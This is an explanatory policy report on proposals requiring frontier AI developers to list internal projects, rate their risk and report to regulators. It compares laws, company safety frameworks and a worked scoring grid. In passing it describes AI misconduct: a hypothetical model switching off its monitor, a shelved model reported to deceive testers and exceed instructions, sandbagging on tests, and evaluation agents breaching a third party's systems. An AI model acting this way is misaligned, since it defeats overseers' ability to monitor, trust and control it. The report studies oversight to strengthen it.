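# Requiring AI companies to classify their internal projects by risk and report the result to regulators

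## The proposed duty and its parts

The proposed legal duty would require companies that train the most capable AI models to list the AI systems they are developing or using in-house, assign each a risk level by stated criteria, and report the result to a regulator. It would also cover work that a company never means to release. No law in force imposes the whole duty on AI companies, but a few impose parts of it, and proposals from 2026 would add others.

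### How a company makes and uses a model before release

The duty would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Statutes need a more precise threshold, which is usually based on computing power. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that most of the law's requirements bind only developers with revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. They also warn that computing power is a rough proxy for risk, since better algorithms can produce a riskier model with less of it.

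Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and other data, which gives it general ability. They then train it further, for instance to make it better at specific tasks or to teach it to refuse harmful requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. A model's abilities can therefore keep rising after the initial training ends, so there is no obvious end point at which a developer could classify the project and report the result.

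Developers test models throughout development, and the versions they test can be rather different from what customers eventually get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) notes that models in development may not yet have completed safety training. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that these are more useful to researchers than models with restrictions.

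Meanwhile, staff use the model for tasks that include AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that this period lasts weeks or months, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Some of the users are other AI systems. Kwon and Casper write that one AI system may decide which other systems to call on, and that an internal research system may have permission to alter experimental code or launch training runs. Customers' chatbots do not get such permissions.

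Internal use means use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, whether or not anyone outside can use it too. Kwon and Casper use "internal deployment" only for systems available solely within the developing organisation, while Charnock and colleagues include released models, because those may also be used for safety-critical work inside the company. The wider definition is safer for a reporting duty, because under the narrow one a company could take a project off the list by releasing the model.

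OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the company's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access. The proposed duty covers research and internal deployment, which regulators currently see little of.

### The four steps

1. The company lists its internal projects. A project here is a piece of AI development or internal use that counts as one item. The list comes first because regulators otherwise don't know what to ask about. A public product leaves traces, such as user reports and press coverage. An internal system leaves none, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably work out for themselves which internal systems exist.

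2. The company assigns each project a risk level, which is one of a small number of ordered categories. AIGI (2025), the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, describes tiers that rank systems by the harm to expect from them, with required safeguards attached to each tier. On that model the level is more than a label, since moving a project up a tier obliges the company to do something.

3. The company sends the regulator a classification report, which contains the list, the levels and the reasons for them. The regulator receives it. In the bare form of the duty the regulator approves nothing, and the company need not wait for an answer.

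4. The company revises the classification when a project changes, and tells the regulator. This is harder than it sounds. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be substantially different, though no single adjustment looked worth reporting. Delaney and colleagues would have the company send an update within 14 days once its earlier safety argument no longer holds, with a quarterly report as a backstop against slow drift.

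The company classifies its internal projects by risk and reports the results. The government imposes the duty and receives the reports. Depending on how legislators write the law, the government may also set the criteria or check the company's classifications.

### One project under six rules

The duty is easy to confuse with other rules for AI companies, and a hypothetical project helps to distinguish them. Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron in January and never plans to sell it. From February, Heron generates training data for the company's next product. In May, the engineers let it launch training runs without human approval. In August, it switches off a monitoring program in the middle of a job. An employee notices and turns the program back on, and nobody is harmed. In November, the company releases a smaller model trained partly on Heron's data.

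Under a licence to develop, the company would have to ask for permission before January, and the regulator could refuse. The government would learn of Heron earlier than under most other rules, but the licence's conditions would determine what it learned about the change in May. Under the classification duty, the company reports and carries on without needing permission. Policymakers in Washington were already weighing company self-assessment against licensing in 2023, when Axios (2023) reported on a draft bill from Senator John Thune that would have had companies test and certify their own systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, takes a position somewhere between the two, since it would require documentation but not a permit. OpenAI argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier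 run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

Testing before release would miss Heron, because the company never releases it. The government's testers might examine the November model closely and still have no reason to suspect that another model had written some of its training data. In the United States such testing rests on an executive order that calls for voluntary government access, as Quartz (2026) reported in June; Anthropic wants binding rules. Testing has one large advantage over classification, because it gives the tester evidence about the model itself and not only the company's opinion of it. Testing also doesn't have to wait for a release. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have government examiners test models in internal use as well.

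An incident report might reveal Heron in August, seven months after its training, but it might not. Under SB 53 a developer must report incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and deceptive behaviour by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is arguable whether switching off a monitor qualifies, and the company would be the first to judge. If it did qualify, the company would ordinarily have 15 days to file. Kwon and Casper object that under this kind of rule regulators learn about failures but not about the normal operations that came before them. A June 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives would require earlier reports. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

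SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party. In November the company would therefore publish the new model's intended uses and the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, except for anything it could redact as a trade secret. It would not have to publish such a report on Heron.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul the following May, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A reader could learn from the framework how the company says it would treat a project like Heron, but not that Heron exists. Some policies also apply before external release. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed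 developers about internal deployment, OpenAI answered that models at or approaching its "Critical" level need additional safeguards during development, even if it never deploys them externally. Publishing a framework is also no longer entirely voluntary. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the standards in it. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), three states (California, New York and Illinois) have laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

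Under the classification duty, the regulator would receive an entry for Heron early in the year, with a risk level and the company's reasons for it, and a revised entry after the change in May. The regulator would not know whether the risk level was right, and it would have no test results unless the law required the company to submit them. If the reports were confidential, the public would learn nothing from them.

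### Who sets the criteria, who applies them, who sees the result

"Self-classification" means that the company assigns the risk level. The term doesn't specify the other two parts of the regime, which are who writes the criteria and who sees the result.

OpenAI has already classified one of its own models in this way. In September 2026 it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this means the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. The company wrote the definition of Critical, judged that its model met it, and announced the result publicly. Other arrangements also rely on the company's judgement but change how the levels are defined and how the result is reported.

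| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who applies them | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rating of Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anyone |
| SB 53's reports on internal use (in force) | The company, in its own framework | The company | A state office, in confidence |
| ARI's plan (proposed) | The company, above minimum standards from the regulator | The company, with government examiners checking | Mostly the regulator |

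Political debate also raises who sets the criteria and who applies them as separate questions. In September 2026 the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four AI companies to give evidence. One possible question, according to *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), was whether companies should apply the criteria themselves by deciding if their models are powerful enough to need independent safety testing. Two months later, the committee addressed who sets the criteria, insisting in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that government must decide which risks society should accept. A government could agree with this and still let companies classify their own projects. Income tax works this way in many countries, where the legislature writes the rules and taxpayers fill in their own returns.

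Who sees the result can also be decided separately from the rest of the duty. Charnock and colleagues would give the public high-level summaries and keep sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties. ARI would require public summaries only of what companies report about safety, evaluation and oversight, because it considers this information less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest.

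### Pieces of the duty, and two difficulties

The parts of this duty that already exist in law are recent. As late as April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer by Stix and colleagues, found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" for highly advanced systems. Since then, California has begun to require periodic assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers to describe how they use their models. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies them to the state but doesn't show what they run. None of these rules requires a list of projects with a risk level for each. ARI's quarterly filings would come closer, but they would cover how far AI has automated a company's research, so they could miss other kinds of risky projects.

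Any version of the duty faces two difficulties. The first is honesty, because the company rates its own projects and a high risk rating may bring expense and delays. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices while government bodies verify what they report, yet Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in SB 53 for verifying the summaries on internal use. The second is secrecy, because a full list of what a frontier developer is building, with notes on which projects are the most powerful, would be valuable to its competitors.

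## What counts as an internal project

A company cannot list its internal projects until somebody decides what counts as one project. Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, could be listed as a single project or as three separate ones for the training run in January, the data generation from February, and the automated launching of training runs from May. The choice affects the risk levels. No single piece may look dangerous if a company splits risky work finely enough, but a dangerous piece can also be obscured by a general description if the company merges everything.

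Legislators could define a project as a model, a training run, a research project, an internal use, or the company's AI work as a whole.

### Models, runs, research projects and uses

The model is the most familiar unit to classify, and the computing thresholds in current law apply to models. This unit suits risks that come from the model itself, such as knowledge of how to make a pathogen. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the model is a poor guide to risk. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Classifying models separately can also miss the risk of combining them. One model might be a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, while another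 has the knowledge but little ability to act on it, and a company could honestly give both a low level. The company could also influence the result by deciding when a modified model counts as a new one.

A list of training runs would give the regulator earlier notice, since a run begins before anyone can use the model. It would not cover later changes, such as new tools and wider access. The computing power used in a run is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the power that a company uses to generate synthetic training data or to try a technique that it then abandons. A company could also divide one long run into stages and list each as a small run.

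A list of research projects would include ideas that no large model yet uses. But a research project has no natural boundary. It is whatever managers fund and name, so a reorganisation could change the list without changing the work. A general model that every team uses might not belong to any project.

Internal use seems the best of these four units for Heron, because the risk rose in May when the engineers gave the model more freedom. Charnock and colleagues also start from use, and call the sensitive kinds of internal work, such as AI research, "privileged tasks". If each use is classified separately, one model can have two entries at different risk levels, one for answering personnel questions and one for launching training runs. But a list of uses would leave out a powerful model that nobody is using yet, even though a thief could copy it. A company could also enter many kinds of work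 as "coding assistance", which might be enough detail for a public summary but not for a regulator to judge the risk level.

### The company as the unit

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect frontier companies to change much more slowly than models, which would make the law easier to keep up to date.

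Their stronger argument is that some serious risks aren't tied to any particular model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a safety system. If a company uses a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its developer's) to build other models or monitor its security, the damage will spread beyond one project. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a process failure can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later.

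A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Existing law already addresses this tactic, for example through the common-control tests in banking regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. They worry more that a spending threshold would miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities spread to them, and they admit that they have no very good solution.

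One risk level for a whole company would barely help a regulator decide which project to ask about. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is mainly about whom the law should cover, and it is compatible with a detailed list. They suggest that a developer writing model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave, could draw the boundaries between its models however it liked, provided that each model it had made public fell under some spec. A classification law could similarly require every model, run and use to fall under some entry. If each entry took the risk level of its riskiest part, a company would gain little by merging projects. The law could discourage splitting them by requiring companies to assess work together with any other work it feeds into.

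### Kwon and Casper's comparison of four frameworks

Kwon and Casper compared how four existing and proposed legal frameworks deal with internal systems: the EU AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025. They found three gaps that appear in all four, in different forms.

| Framework | Unclear scope | One-time checks on changing systems | What regulators cannot see |
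|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Appears to cover systems for a company's own use, but the boundaries of the research exemptions are untested | Reassessment follows a "material" change, and the company judges what is material | Detailed model reports accompany market placement; for purely internal systems, regulators mostly get a high-level framework |
| SB 53 | Covers internal use but doesn't define "extensively" | Quarterly summaries, with the company's own criteria for updates in between | Underlying test data, and which developers the law covers |
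| RAISE Act | Same undefined term; limited to models with a link to New York | Same as SB 53 | Underlying test data; developers register, but their systems don't |
| Senate bill | Broad duties, but "deploy" means release outside the company | Annual updates to Congress; treats deployment as a single event | Officials can demand code and model weights, but must know whom to ask |

The Senate bill is the clearest example of how the gaps work together. All covered developers would have to hand over materials on request, but the ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a system left the company. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the law, and that officials might never find out without a whistleblower. Officials have no power to demand to know how large a system is and what it does until they have established that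 the law covers it, but they need those facts to establish this.

A compulsory list of projects would remove this circularity. It would do less to clarify scope, because what counts as a project would itself be unclear.

Kwon and Casper trace the gaps to product regulation, which assumes that development ends before use begins. But an AI system that helps build its successor is both a working tool and a development project. One remedy they discuss is a test based on function: whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Another is a mechanical limit, such as a cap on the total computing power a company uses to run the system. The functional test follows the risk more closely but depends on the company's own account, while the mechanical limit is easier to verify but may have little to do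 with risk. Kwon and Casper don't choose between them. They base their analysis on the text of the laws rather than on company filings, so it shows where a company could avoid oversight, but not whether any company has.

### Where research ends under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a system into service or on the market. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reads both as fairly narrow.

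The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when use begins. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. On Pistillo's reading, Heron's training in January would be exempt, but its work from February would not be if staff in the EU used the model or its output. The main difficulty is identifying when use begins, because use can overlap with development. Pistillo cites Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, which describes internal use of several snapshots during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on".

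Article 2(6) depends on the word "scientific", which the Act doesn't define. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once the resulting system is in service. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows the criteria of scale and purpose from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research involves less than a tonne of a substance a year in controlled conditions, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, a deliberately flawed model built to study deception would count as scientific, while work on using the company's chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented.

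Neither test is very reliable. Scientific projects can be enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and research that begins without a product in mind may still shape the next commercial model.

The Act applies to general-purpose models only once they are "on the market". Under another recital, a model counts as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most useful internal models would meet this condition, since they need tools and access to do their work. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes training data for the next commercial release would arguably not qualify for this exemption.

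Pistillo still regards the Act's application to internal use as an open question. Kwon and Casper reach similar conclusions about the exemptions, but they rely on Pistillo's analysis, so their agreement adds little independent support.

### "Extensively" and other undefined triggers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that neither law specifies whether "extensively" refers to the length of use, its volume, the degree of integration, or how much the company relies on the results.

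These readings can give opposite results. Suppose 2,000 employees use a model to edit documents, while one team lets the same model change training code for a weekend. The editing is more extensive by volume, but the code changes are probably more dangerous. A company could reasonably argue that only the editing counts as extensive.

The gap is narrower than it first appears, since both laws also require developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and that provision doesn't contain the word "extensively". The phrase "substantially modified enough to require disclosures" may cause more trouble, because developers must describe how they decide when a model meets that test, but they write the test themselves. For a classification duty, a list of tasks and permissions would be safer than a word like "extensively". Charnock and colleagues' privileged tasks would be a reasonable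 place to start.

### Five hard cases

A company that sells a model may also keep a helpful-only version, with fewer safeguards, for its staff. This version might not appear on a list of models, because the company has already assessed and released the model. Delaney and colleagues would include it because they count any system that poses a higher risk than anything the company has released, and having fewer safeguards is enough to qualify. They cite Anthropic's use of a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview in a virology trial. Charnock and colleagues' definition would also cover that trial, because evaluating models is a privileged task, but it would not cover the same version if staff used it only to write advertisements. A classification law could make sure such versions are covered by requiring a separate entry for any version with weaker safeguards.

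A team of agents writing training code causes a different problem, because it might consist of a hundred copies of one small model, which would appear on a list of models as a single unremarkable entry. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a team is safer than one large model just because its members took less computing power to train. A list of uses would work better here, with one entry covering the whole workflow and everything it has permission to change.

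Suppose three researchers experiment on a tiny model and discover how to train large ones at a tenth of the usual cost. The tiny model is harmless, its training run uses little compute, and nobody is using the result. The risk comes from the knowledge, which a rival could steal or the company could apply to a much larger model. Only a list of research projects, or a duty on the whole company, would cover this work, and even then the company couldn't have known the project's risk level before the discovery. A rule for such discoveries is also difficult to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a statute describing which algorithms are dangerous might itself reveal valuable secrets.

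It can be unclear which operations to count when a training run stops partway. Suppose a developer uses 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations, finds a fault, returns to a version saved at 0.5 × 10²⁶, and uses another 0.4 × 10²⁶ from there. The company has now used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the common threshold of 10²⁶, but only 0.9 × 10²⁶ went into the finished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this kind of question to show that a threshold needs detailed rules behind it. If the developer abandons the run, staff could still use the saved versions, so the run's entry should stay on the list until the company deletes them.

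A company whose engineers fine-tune a model every day could claim to have one project or 365 a year. One entry is more practical, but it goes out of date. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems can fork, so that one assessed model becomes several variants that develop separately. Delaney and colleagues would let a company report on the riskiest of several similar models and explain why the argument extends to the others. Each day's version of a model will look almost identical to the previous day's, so the company should compare it with the last version it classified.

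### When to classify again

Fixed dates are the simplest trigger for reclassification, and Charnock and colleagues consider them easier to enforce and verify than triggers based on change. However, they can delay reclassification. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. A six-week period can fall entirely between two quarterly reports.

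A trigger based on measured changes in capability would prompt a report sooner, but it would miss what happened to Heron in May, when the model gained freedom but not ability. It could also miss the removal of refusal training if the tests measure skill rather than willingness to help with harmful requests. Models may also deliberately underperform in tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a legal trigger that depends on finding dangerous properties gives companies a reason not to look for them, so a law that used this trigger would also need to require the tests.

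A change in permissions is easier to establish, because somebody has to grant the access. This trigger would catch Heron in May but miss the model that engineers fine-tune daily, which could become much more capable while its permissions stayed the same. Sources also disagree about how small a change should count. The EU code of practice mentions access to additional tools as a reason to update a report, whereas Delaney and colleagues treat the addition of a single tool as minor. Both positions seem too general, because tools range from a calculator to the ability to launch a training run. The rule should depend on what the tool allows the model to do.

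The practical proposals combine triggers for reporting. Charnock and colleagues would require a report after any significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, though they leave the definition of "significant" to future work. They also concede that frequent changes might lead companies to rush their reports. Delaney and colleagues, who are more specific, would require an update on systems within their scope when a model's ability, inclination or opportunity to cause harm has increased since the last report, or after a serious unforeseen incident. Heron's interference with its monitor in August might well require such an update.

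Even under these combinations, the regulator might not learn of the cheap training method until the next quarterly report, and perhaps not even then, because the discovery involves neither a more capable model nor a new permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies also disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whatever the company calls it. The company would then have to report its decision to train a large model with the new method, though the regulator still wouldn't hear about the experiment on the day it succeeded.

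## How a risk level is assigned

Once a company has decided what goes on its list, it has to give each entry a risk level. The level could measure what the model can do, how much harm to expect once safeguards are in place, or what permissions the model has and in what setting people use it. The same project can score high on one measure and low on another. If a law required "the risk level" without specifying which measure to use, companies would report levels that a regulator couldn't compare.

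### What a level can measure

Suppose that Heron, the hypothetical internal model, is a competent programmer but clearly weaker than the company's best model. It ranks in the middle by capability. It ranks near the top by permissions from May, when engineers let it launch training runs without approval. It might still rank low by expected harm, because a monitoring program checks every run and staff can stop one within minutes. In August, Heron switches the monitor off. Its capability and permissions have not changed, but the low estimate of harm is no longer credible.

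Capability is the easiest of these to define in advance, and a company can't lower it by promising to be careful. But a scale based only on capability gives the same rating to a model in a sealed test environment and one with free access to the company's servers. Permissions are easier to check than capability, but a scale based only on them would rank a powerful idle model low. Expected harm is closest to what a regulator wants to know, but it also depends most on the company's opinion of its own safeguards.

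Expected harm also needs a baseline. Delaney and colleagues would have companies argue that internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than the AI systems and other tools already available to the public. This comparison is sensible for deciding whether to go ahead, but it means that a project's level could fall when a competitor releases a stronger model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces it, and that OpenAI stays more protective than the other developer. A regulator tracking projects over several years would do better with an absolute level, and could read the comparison with public models in the company's reasons.

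### The companies' scales and the EU's tiers

OpenAI classifies models by their capability in three areas, using two levels, High and Critical. It dropped "low" and "medium" in 2025 because it didn't use them in its decisions. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a new kind of threat.

| Area | What reaches High | What High requires inside the company | What reaches Critical |
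|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for a novice in making a known threat | Security controls | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
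| AI self-improvement | The equivalent of a good mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Security controls | Fully automated AI research |

High also requires safeguards before release. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At both levels, the framework covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. In the third column, High requires only security controls for self-improvement, which is odd because this is the area most concerned with work inside the company. The framework partly addresses this elsewhere by listing a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response to models that can act alone for long periods.

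OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes what the framework calls a holistic judgment, so the scores don't automatically determine the risk level. The group also recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level for Astra. It confirmed the level on September 1 and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol series uses tools. From August 7, before the Critical level was confirmed, the company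 extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so a higher risk level can require substantial computing power even for a model that stays inside the company.

The scale also starts at a high level of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas California's SB 53 starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A project that might plausibly kill 500 people would count under the statute but not under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and acknowledges there that the two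 documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A classification law would have to specify which definition the levels use.

Anthropic has moved away from risk levels. Its original policy paired capability levels with required precautions, which it called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the precautions in place in time, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February with a substantially different one, also voluntary, which it said would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on a safety roadmap and externally reviewed risk reports, and covers the old levels in an appendix. The policy also applies to internal use. Delaney and colleagues note that version 3.0 includes a threshold for models with "high-stakes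 sabotage opportunities", and that Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before it let staff use Claude Mythos Preview. A risk report can contain far more information than a level, but a regulator sorting dozens of projects would still have to turn each report into a level.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets capability thresholds, called critical capability levels. Delaney and colleagues point to its safeguards for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control. These safeguards are examples of what the company might do at a given level, and the company doesn't commit to them.

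The EU's code of practice uses risk tiers but lets each company define them. For each systemic risk, a company that signs the code sets measurable tiers, based mainly on capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, justifies that decision in detail, and goes ahead with development, release or use only if it is. The code counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and its definition of "use" includes use by the company itself. It is still unsettled whether the AI Act, which underlies the code, covers purely internal models. Even if it does, companies define their own tiers, so a model in one company's second tier could be more dangerous than one in another's third.

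### A model that missed the bar

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, a decision based more on the model's behaviour than its capability. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026 and expected a major improvement, especially in work without human help. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

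The two models would have been hard to tell apart on a capability scale. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as skilled at cyberattacks as its predecessor, both belonged at Critical, yet OpenAI released one and shelved the other. Only a measure of expected harm distinguishes them. Under the Preparedness Framework, one permitted safety argument is that a model has shown minimal signs of deception or scheming, and evidence that the model deceived its testers undermines that argument.

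The episode is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a valuable product because of its own standard. It is only one case, though, and OpenAI both set the standard and judged that the model fell short of it. The confirmation also came only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story. Under the classification duty, a regulator would have had an entry for the model well before then, and would have kept it after the release was shelved, because shelving a release doesn't by itself stop staff from using the model. In the statement, Jain treats safety inside the company and safety for users as parts of one standard.

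### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for internal use. They consider two sources of threat: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. Either could sabotage AI research, cause a catastrophe directly, or take the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's control. For each source, the company gives evidence on whether the model or person has the skill to do the harm covertly, is inclined to do it, and would have the opportunity.

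| Source of threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Scores on difficult benchmarks; tests of AI research and software engineering; contribution to the company's real research; ability to reason covertly | Behaviour when it seems unwatched; cheating on tasks; signs of deception in its internal activity; logs of misbehaviour | Uses and permissions; monitoring; security tests; trials in which a model tries to defeat the safeguards |
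| An insider | Help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what public models give; dangerous-capability scores; resistance to attempts to get round refusals | Background checks; records of security violations; numbers of people flagged | Who has access to what; logging; barriers to copying; defences against manipulation and coercion |

Among the more concrete indicators, a company would report what fraction of the engineering tasks in its own codebase the model can solve, how much model-written code enters production without human review, and what fraction of known bad behaviour its monitors catch. For insiders, it would count the people at each level of access, including those who can use versions with reduced safeguards. It would submit the insider evidence to the regulator in a confidential annex, because a description of the defences would help someone get past them.

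Delaney and colleagues expect the argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm will weaken first, because models keep improving. The argument that it lacks the opportunity is strongest when the company regularly tests its controls by attacking them. In the long run, they expect motive to matter most, because a very capable model with wide access may have both the means and the opportunity. They also want each report to present the strongest counterarguments to its conclusion and explain any evidence it leaves out.

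Applied to Heron, the scheme would bring the August incident to the regulator's attention as evidence of motive, whereas a capability scale would leave it out. But the scheme doesn't produce a level. Using the lowest of the three factors as the project's level would reflect the fact that harm requires all three, but it would also let a company rest its whole case on one reassuring factor, which Delaney and colleagues want to avoid. The scheme works better as a standard for the reasons in a classification report, and a simpler rule could set the level.

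### A worked example

One simple rule multiplies a score for capability by a score for permissions. The scores and cut-offs here are invented, as are the projects.

| Score | Capability: longest software task the model usually completes alone | Permissions: the most it can do without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under an hour of a skilled person's work | Answer questions |
| 2 | Up to a day | Run code in a sealed environment |
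| 3 | Up to a week | Change shared code or data |
| 4 | More than a week | Launch training runs or change security systems |

A product of 1 to 4 is Low, 5 to 9 is Medium, and 10 or more is High. As of May, Heron can do several days' work alone and launch training runs. Kestrel, the company's newest and strongest model, so far only runs code in sealed tests. Wren is a small, old model that tidies the shared codebase overnight.

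| Project | Capability | Permissions | Product | Level | Level if High starts at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 3 | 4 | 12 | High | High |
| Kestrel | 4 | 2 | 8 | Medium | High |
| Wren | 1 | 3 | 3 | Low | Low |

Lowering the upper cut-off from 10 to 8 raises only Kestrel to High. The model is the same, but the company must now take whatever precautions the law requires at that level. Under the original cut-off, the company's most capable model is not rated High. That would be a mistake if the main worry is theft, because the permissions the model had don't matter to a thief. A legislator could fix this without changing the cut-off by rating every project with a capability score of 4 as High.

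Kestrel's level also depends on a judgement about whether its tests are sealed. If an assessor decides that they aren't, and that the model could reach shared code, its permissions score rises to 3 and its product to 12, which is High under either cut-off. This worry is realistic, since OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards describes the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", in which agents running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised a third party's systems.

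The grid leaves out safeguards. Subtracting points for good monitoring would bring the level closer to expected harm, but it would give the company a way to argue the level down. Reporting one level before safeguards and another after them would avoid this, though it would make the form longer.

### Whether different people reach the same level

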